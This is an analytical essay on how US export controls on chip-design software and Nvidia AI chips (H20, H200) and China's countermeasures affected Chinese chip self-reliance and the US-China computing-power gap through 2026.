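In May 2025 BIS sent letters telling the main suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling to China. On Trivium China's podcast that month, Schaefer roughly estimated that the three leaders, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, had 85 to 90 percent of the Chinese market. Perhaps four to ten Chinese firms shared the rest, and Empyrean was the best known of them.

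Schaefer said China had been trying to make this software for 10 or 15 years without much success, despite its strength in other kinds of software. She gave three main reasons:

- **Complexity.** The software must simulate how a chip's billions of transistors affect each other. Its developers need to understand semiconductor physics and advanced mathematics as well as programming.
- **Research costs.** Schaefer had read that Cadence spends 40 percent of its revenue on research and development.
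- **Customers who rarely switch.** A chip designer builds its whole process around one set of tools and hires engineers who know them. A new supplier therefore struggles to earn the revenue it needs to improve its product.

The Chinese newspaper Securities Times reported that domestic suppliers could easily take over the three leaders' business. Schaefer agreed that these suppliers could double their market share if the foreign companies left, but that would still be less than a third of the market. She expected a sudden change to be very disruptive for Chinese chip designers. She did not know how sudden it would be, because designers with the software installed on their own computers could keep using it for a long time, while those with cloud subscriptions might lose access at once.

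Washington lifted the cut-off by July, too soon to settle the question. On Trivium China's podcast at the end of that month, Polk mentioned an argument that China's rare-earth controls had forced the US to retreat on both design software and Nvidia's H20 chip. Schaefer doubted this for the H20, since MOFCOM had called that concession a unilateral American decision. The argument is stronger for the software, because Washington lifted those limits within weeks of China's promise in London to approve rare-earth licences.

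It is unclear how much market share Chinese suppliers have gained since then. The scare gave customers a reason to try them, but switching became less urgent once the foreign products returned. Beijing evidently still considers software a weakness, since the 2026 plan lists it among the fields that need breakthroughs, although software covers much more than chip design.

### The warning against Huawei's chips

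On 13 May 2025, a day after the tariff truce, BIS also issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, China's main substitutes for Nvidia chips. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably developed or produced these AI chips in violation of US export controls, so using them anywhere in the world might also be a violation. The guidance was not binding, but Schaefer called it "quite shocking" because it implied that Chinese companies might not be allowed to use Chinese chips.

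On 21 May MOFCOM threatened to use China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law to punish anyone who helped carry out the American measure. Polk and Combs discussed the threat the next day on Trivium China's podcast. Polk noted that it had little immediate effect, because foreign companies weren't using Huawei's chips and Huawei couldn't make enough of them even for China. Combs thought Beijing had chosen a frightening but mostly empty threat because it wanted to preserve the truce. Polk worried more that companies would eventually be unable to obey both American and Chinese law.

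Schaefer thought a binding rule might end this restraint. In her account, China had usually retaliated in ways that left room for reconciliation. It chose its corporate targets carefully, did not punish them very harshly, and let them regain favour, for example by investing more in China. This made sense while Beijing still wanted American investment and could hope to negotiate the US controls away. If Washington extended its controls to Huawei's chips and refused to discuss them in trade talks, Beijing would have less to gain from holding back, and Schaefer said its retaliation could then be "quite extreme".

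Her reasoning is plausible, but something less severe than a Huawei rule provoked China's sweeping rare-earth rules of October 2025. China suspended them the following month, so even then it had kept the option to reverse course.

### Did US controls cause the drive for self-reliance?

Schaefer said in July 2025 that losing access to AI chips had "lit a fire" under Chinese developers. She thought the US should have kept selling China slightly inferior chips from the start, so that China stayed dependent on American technology. In her view, it was too late by 2025 because Beijing knew Washington could change its mind at any moment.

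The opposing view is that China wanted self-reliance long before 2022 and would have pursued it whatever Washington did. Much of the evidence supports the first half of this claim. The Big Fund dates from 2014. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published the next year, made chips a priority, and DIGITIMES gives the official goals as 40 percent self-sufficiency by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. According to TrendForce, the fund had already identified Piotech as an equipment maker worth backing in its first phase. Schaefer's own history of Chinese design software begins well before the controls.

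The October 2022 rules therefore cannot have started the drive, but some of the acceleration before then may have been a response to earlier US sanctions. Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. Combs said Beijing had been centralising research funding and coordination since 2018, especially since 2021.

The controls probably had their largest effect on Chinese companies, which until then could usually buy better foreign products regardless of what the government wanted. Bao told Lim that the controls made these companies "more willing to seek domestic alternatives". Alibaba, for example, was reportedly considering Huawei's AI chips after losing access to Nvidia's best ones. New customers give Chinese suppliers revenue and the chance to find and fix faults, which state money can't easily replace. The Big Fund's shift from fabs towards equipment and materials also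 fits Schaefer's view, since the US and its allies restricted both.

Chipmaking equipment should offer the clearest test, but the evidence is thin. China's equipment imports were still growing in early 2026, though more slowly as domestic capacity expanded, according to TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026). Growth could have slowed because fabs were switching to Chinese tools or because they had stockpiled foreign ones earlier. Measuring the effect of the controls would require comparable figures for the share of Chinese-made tools in Chinese fabs before and after 2022, and even those would not show how fast the share would have grown without the controls.

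The controls seem to have sped up China's existing drive for chip self-reliance, though nobody can say by how much. The two sides disagree less about the present. Schaefer also expects China to keep pushing for self-reliance even if it can buy American chips again.

Polk argued more generally that export controls are effective in the short term but "sort of undermine themselves in the long term", because the target looks for substitutes. He said an aggressive control is a tool "you can kind of only pull once". He applied this argument to China too, since its rare-earth controls had pushed other governments to develop new supplies.

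That last claim is too strong. China used its rare-earth controls twice in 2025, and Washington tightened its chip rules repeatedly after 2022. A control keeps working as long as the target lacks a good substitute, which could be many years for design software or advanced lithography. New rare-earth projects in the Gulf were years away when Combs discussed them in May 2025. Polk conceded that it takes years to know whether a control has achieved its goal.

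## Whether the controls hold back Chinese AI

Even if the controls sped up China's chip industry, they could still be worthwhile if they keep Chinese AI behind in the meantime. Schaefer doubts they were the best way to do this. On Trivium China's podcast in July 2025, she accepted the aim of keeping China a little behind but said the US had done things "out of order".

### Schaefer's argument

The argument has three steps:

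1. Chinese companies would have stayed on American technology if Washington had let them. For years policymakers begged for domestic operating systems and databases, but companies kept buying foreign ones because it was easier than doing their own research. The US could have withheld the latest versions of a few products and sold China the rest.
2. Washington instead cut off supplies and kept tightening. Beijing stopped trusting American supplies, and Chinese companies spent more on research because they had to.
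3. Later offers can't restore that trust, so reopening sales no longer slows the push for self-reliance.

The first step rests mostly on Schaefer's long experience of Chinese tech policy, though Nvidia's near-monopoly in China in 2022 is consistent with it. The second step is weaker if, as she says, the mood in China changed in 2018, after US measures against Huawei and ZTE. That was four years before the AI chip controls, so milder rules in 2022 might not have reversed the change. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a note from July 2025, is more favorable to her argument. It says that keeping China dependent was "arguably viable" until October 2022.

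Schaefer also complained that the controls had no defined goal. Washington never told Beijing what would get them lifted, so they gave China no reason to change its behaviour. American officials worry that China will be first to artificial general intelligence, but Schaefer pointed out that there is no accepted standard for recognising it, so the AI race has no clear finish either. A defender of the controls could answer that the Biden administration did have a goal, which was the largest possible lead. That goal doesn't require China to change its behaviour, but it also gives the US no point at which to declare success and stop.

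Schaefer had a more practical objection to the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped how many advanced chips many countries could buy. She imagined a Saudi buyer who wants 60,000 chips but is allowed only 50,000, and who gets the other 10,000 from China even though the Chinese chips are worse.

In 2025 China would have struggled to supply many such buyers. If one top Nvidia chip does the work of four Huawei chips, as one estimate discussed below suggests, a buyer would need 40,000 Huawei chips to replace 10,000 from Nvidia. That is a fifth of the 200,000 AI chips that the US Commerce Department thought Huawei could make that year. The objection becomes stronger as Chinese output grows. It was never tested, because the Trump administration dropped the rule before the caps took effect.

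### The H20

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China, and in July it reversed the decision. The H20 is too weak to train large models well, but its fast memory suits it to inference (running a finished model for users). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim of allowing sales was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Schaefer thought a similar strategy would have worked years earlier.

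Lutnick also suggested that the US had given up the H20 restrictions in return for rare-earth magnets. Rhodium Group noted that this contradicted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had told the Senate there would be no such trade.

Schaefer doubted that Beijing had made a deal for the H20, partly because MOFCOM had called the decision unilateral. Also, on the day she spoke, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible security risks in the H20, which would be odd if Beijing had just given up its best bargaining tool to get the chip. She thought Beijing might see the offer as a "poisoned apple" that would weaken its own chipmakers, or might resent getting a concession it had not requested. She stressed that she did not know what the negotiators had said.

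MOFCOM's statement is weak evidence, since Beijing would not want to look desperate for American chips. Both governments could also be telling the truth, if Washington offered the H20 without being asked, hoping to get magnets. But Schaefer's reading gained some support in August. According to Liu's *Trump relaxed restrictions on a key AI chip for China*, the Financial Times reported that month that Beijing had asked for relief on high-bandwidth memory. Huawei needs that memory for its own AI chips.

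Beijing's security worries stemmed from the US AI plan of 23 July 2025, which proposed using location checks in advanced chips to catch smuggling. Schaefer pointed out that Washington had spent five years worrying about hidden access through TikTok, Huawei equipment and Chinese port cranes, and now wanted a tracking system in hardware that China would depend on. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors.

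By mid-August China's internet regulator had told more than a dozen companies to stop buying the H20, according to US media reports relayed in Trivium China's *Beijing pressures firms over Nvidia's H20 chip* (2025). The companies still wanted the chip. The research firm Bernstein estimated that they would have bought 1.5 million in 2025 without US restrictions. Huawei's best chips could calculate faster than the H20 but had slower memory, and Huawei could not make enough of them.

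### The H200

Polk suggested on the July podcast that the administration might end up selling "increasingly more advanced chips" if it really believed in keeping China dependent. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 percent surcharge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China (5)* (2025). Tom's Hardware estimates that the H200 has about six times the performance of the H20, and the chip is powerful enough for serious AI training.

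Polk had also thought that Beijing might offer to buy large numbers of American chips to reduce its trade surplus. It did nearly the opposite in 2026:

- **January.** Washington limited sales to China to half the number sold to American customers, according to ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*. Reuters then reported that Beijing had told customs officers to block the chips. Two weeks later China approved purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, as Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) noted. ETO put the total at 400,000 chips.
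- **February.** A US official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold China a single H200.
- **May.** The US had approved about ten Chinese buyers, for up to 75,000 chips each, but TrendForce knew of no deliveries.
- **July.** Another US official said that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.
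- **August.** ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing was licensing imports case by case, and companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, as James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, explained.
- **November.** Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the chips to China.

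Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products in the quarter ending in October, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That was about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter.

Many of the chips apparently went no further than Hong Kong. CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026) reported that hundreds of thousands were idle there. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. Even 200,000 chips for $2.4 billion would be $12,000 each, about the list price of one of Nvidia's workstation graphics cards.

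Trivium's public comments on the H200 were cautious at first. Its headlines about a reported Chinese import ban, and later about a reported approval for the AI company DeepSeek, ended in question marks. The firm was less careful in March, when Trivium China's *Tencent signals purchases of Nvidia H200s* (2026) announced "fresh confirmation" that the chips were entering China because a Tencent executive had said that "higher-end imported GPUs are now becoming available again". The quoted remark did not name the H200 or mention a delivery. Two months later there were still no known shipments.

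Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. In October ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of the workstation cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to a Reuters report cited in *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says (1)* (2026). Nvidia warned that it might not be able to fill the orders.

Schaefer's third step therefore fits these events well. Customers would have kept relying on American chips, and Beijing restrained them. ETO reported that Beijing even considered making companies buy a quota of domestic chips with every H200 order. But the episode can't show that earlier US controls caused this resistance, since Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls and might have protected it anyway. It is also unclear whether Beijing alone ended the sales, because Nvidia stopped in the same week that Washington tightened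 its rules on Chinese access to AI chips.

### The case for withholding chips

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, thinks the controls are working because China is weakest in computing power. In *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview, he compared the US and China by multiplying the number of chips each can make by their quality.

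On paper, Huawei's best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, was slightly worse than Nvidia's three-year-old H100 and about a quarter as powerful as Nvidia's best. Huawei planned nothing better than the 910C until late 2027. By then, under both companies' plans, Nvidia's newest chip would have 26 times the performance of Huawei's. McGuire's explanation was that SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, is probably stuck at the 7-nanometre generation, so Huawei cannot improve them by packing in more transistors.

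McGuire then estimated how many chips Huawei would need to match Nvidia in 2027. If Nvidia makes 7 to 8 million, each equivalent to 26 of Huawei's, Huawei would need about 200 million. He assumed that 30 percent of Huawei's chips would be usable after manufacturing, that 75 percent of those would still be usable after packaging, and that half of China's capacity for chips this advanced would go to AI chips. He concluded that Huawei would need 11 million wafers a year, compared with the 17 million of all kinds that TSMC makes.

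This figure seems, if anything, too low. With 66 chips on a wafer, as for Nvidia's A100, the two survival rates alone imply more than 13 million wafers. McGuire's simplifications matter more. He assumed that every chip from each company was that company's best model, which he admitted was probably inaccurate. He also compared Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide sales, while the US has somewhat more than half of global computing power. Even half the target would be far out of reach, but China could build strong AI without matching the US.

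Estimates of Huawei's output also vary widely. Bernstein expected about 700,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while the Commerce Department estimated 200,000. Rhodium Group traced part of the disagreement to chips that Huawei had illicitly obtained from TSMC through two Chinese design companies. Those chips raised Huawei's output but were not evidence that China could make more. Even the higher estimate supports McGuire's main point, because Nvidia was making about 5 million chips that year. Huawei's 700,000 chips, each with a quarter of the performance, would have about 3.5 percent of the combined computing power of Nvidia's.

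McGuire was defending a policy he had helped to run, but Nvidia has an interest in the opposite conclusion. If Washington lets it sell chips slightly better than the best Chinese chip, Nvidia gains by exaggerating how good Chinese chips are. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had said China was "nanoseconds behind".

The last argument against sales is that Beijing will pursue self-reliance with or without them. Rhodium Group argued in July 2025 that China would not let its security depend on its main adversary. It added that letting Nvidia sell better chips as Huawei improves gives Beijing another reason to support Huawei, because each Chinese advance also lets China buy a better American chip. As long as Huawei can't meet demand, Nvidia chips sold in China mostly add to the country's computing power instead of replacing Huawei chips.

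Schaefer's conclusion that it was too late to slow China's self-reliance strengthens this case. If American sales no longer slow it, they mainly give China more computing power. Her argument works better as a criticism of past policy than as a reason to sell H200s now.

### Why good Chinese models don't settle the question

In early 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model performed well enough to convince some observers that the controls had failed. The best Chinese models are still only some months behind the leading American ones. The controls were meant to create a large lead, but the small gap doesn't necessarily mean they have failed, because there are several ways to build a good model despite them.

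Some Chinese companies have got around the controls. According to Rhodium Group, DeepSeek had used Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer legally buy. In early 2026, Chinese companies reportedly considered buying H200s on the black market because Chinese customs was holding up legal ones (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*). Others rented American chips in foreign data centres, which the US restricted only in November 2026. That month it also added seven Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. A good model trained on smuggled or rented chips is evidence of weak enforcement, but it doesn't show that China can do without the chips.

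More efficient training is stronger evidence against the controls, because it lets developers do more with the chips they have. A shortage may encourage them to look for more efficient methods. But American companies can also adopt published methods and apply them to far more chips.

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also complicates the comparison. It saves a developer much of the computing and experimentation that went into the stronger model, and chip controls do little to prevent it. A country that relies on distillation may stay within a few months of the leader but be unable to overtake it.

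Comparing the best models also leaves out how widely each country can use them. Companies need chips to serve customers as well as to train models, and when the US reopened H20 sales, Rhodium Group thought China's shortage of chips for serving customers was the more pressing one.

Schaefer's opponents in Washington say nobody can measure where China would be without the controls. She rejected this, citing the change she had seen in China after 2018, which was a greater effort to replace American technology. But we can't infer from that effort how good Chinese models would be if their developers had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips throughout, and her opponents are right on that point.

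### Two scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, has the newest estimates of the gap in computing power. It compares the computing power installed in the US with the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

In the first scenario, Washington makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big US cloud providers. The US lead peaks at 7 times in 2027 and then shrinks. In the second, Washington stops smuggling and unregulated rental and withdraws the H200 licences, which doubles the lead from 6 times to 12 in 2027. The result in 2030 depends on how fast China's own chip production grows:

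| US policy | US lead in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals and regulated rental | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

China would have 20 or 33 percent as much computing power as the US under the first policy, and 6 or 20 percent under the second. The higher figure in each pair assumes fast growth in China's own chip production. Strict enforcement would lower China's percentage by about 13 or 14 points, and fast growth would raise it by about the same amount.

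These estimates allow a rough test of Schaefer's argument. Suppose strict enforcement made Chinese chip output grow quickly instead of slowly. The US would then lead by 5 times in 2030 with or without strict enforcement, and enforcement would only give it a larger lead in the years before. If enforcement had no effect on Chinese output and that output grew slowly, strict enforcement would raise the 2030 lead from 5 times to 17 times.

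The second possibility seems closer to the truth now. Beijing resisted the H200 even when it was available, so more sales would probably not make it relax. Bao's doubts about further policy support for SMIC support the same conclusion. Strict enforcement could still speed up Chinese production by sending more customers to Huawei, but Huawei already has more demand than it can meet. The case for tight controls is therefore stronger in 2026 than Schaefer's account of their history suggests.

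In September 2026, Wessner concluded in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. He recommended combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in US innovation.

The value of a delay depends partly on how AI develops. Companies already use AI to help build new models, and Rhodium Group thinks models that build their successors without human help may be getting close. If the first country to reach that point gains a decisive lead, a delay of a few years could be worth almost any loss of sales. If progress stays gradual, China has time to catch up, and the long-term growth of its chip industry matters more. Rhodium Group expects Washington to avoid committing fully to either policy, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation.
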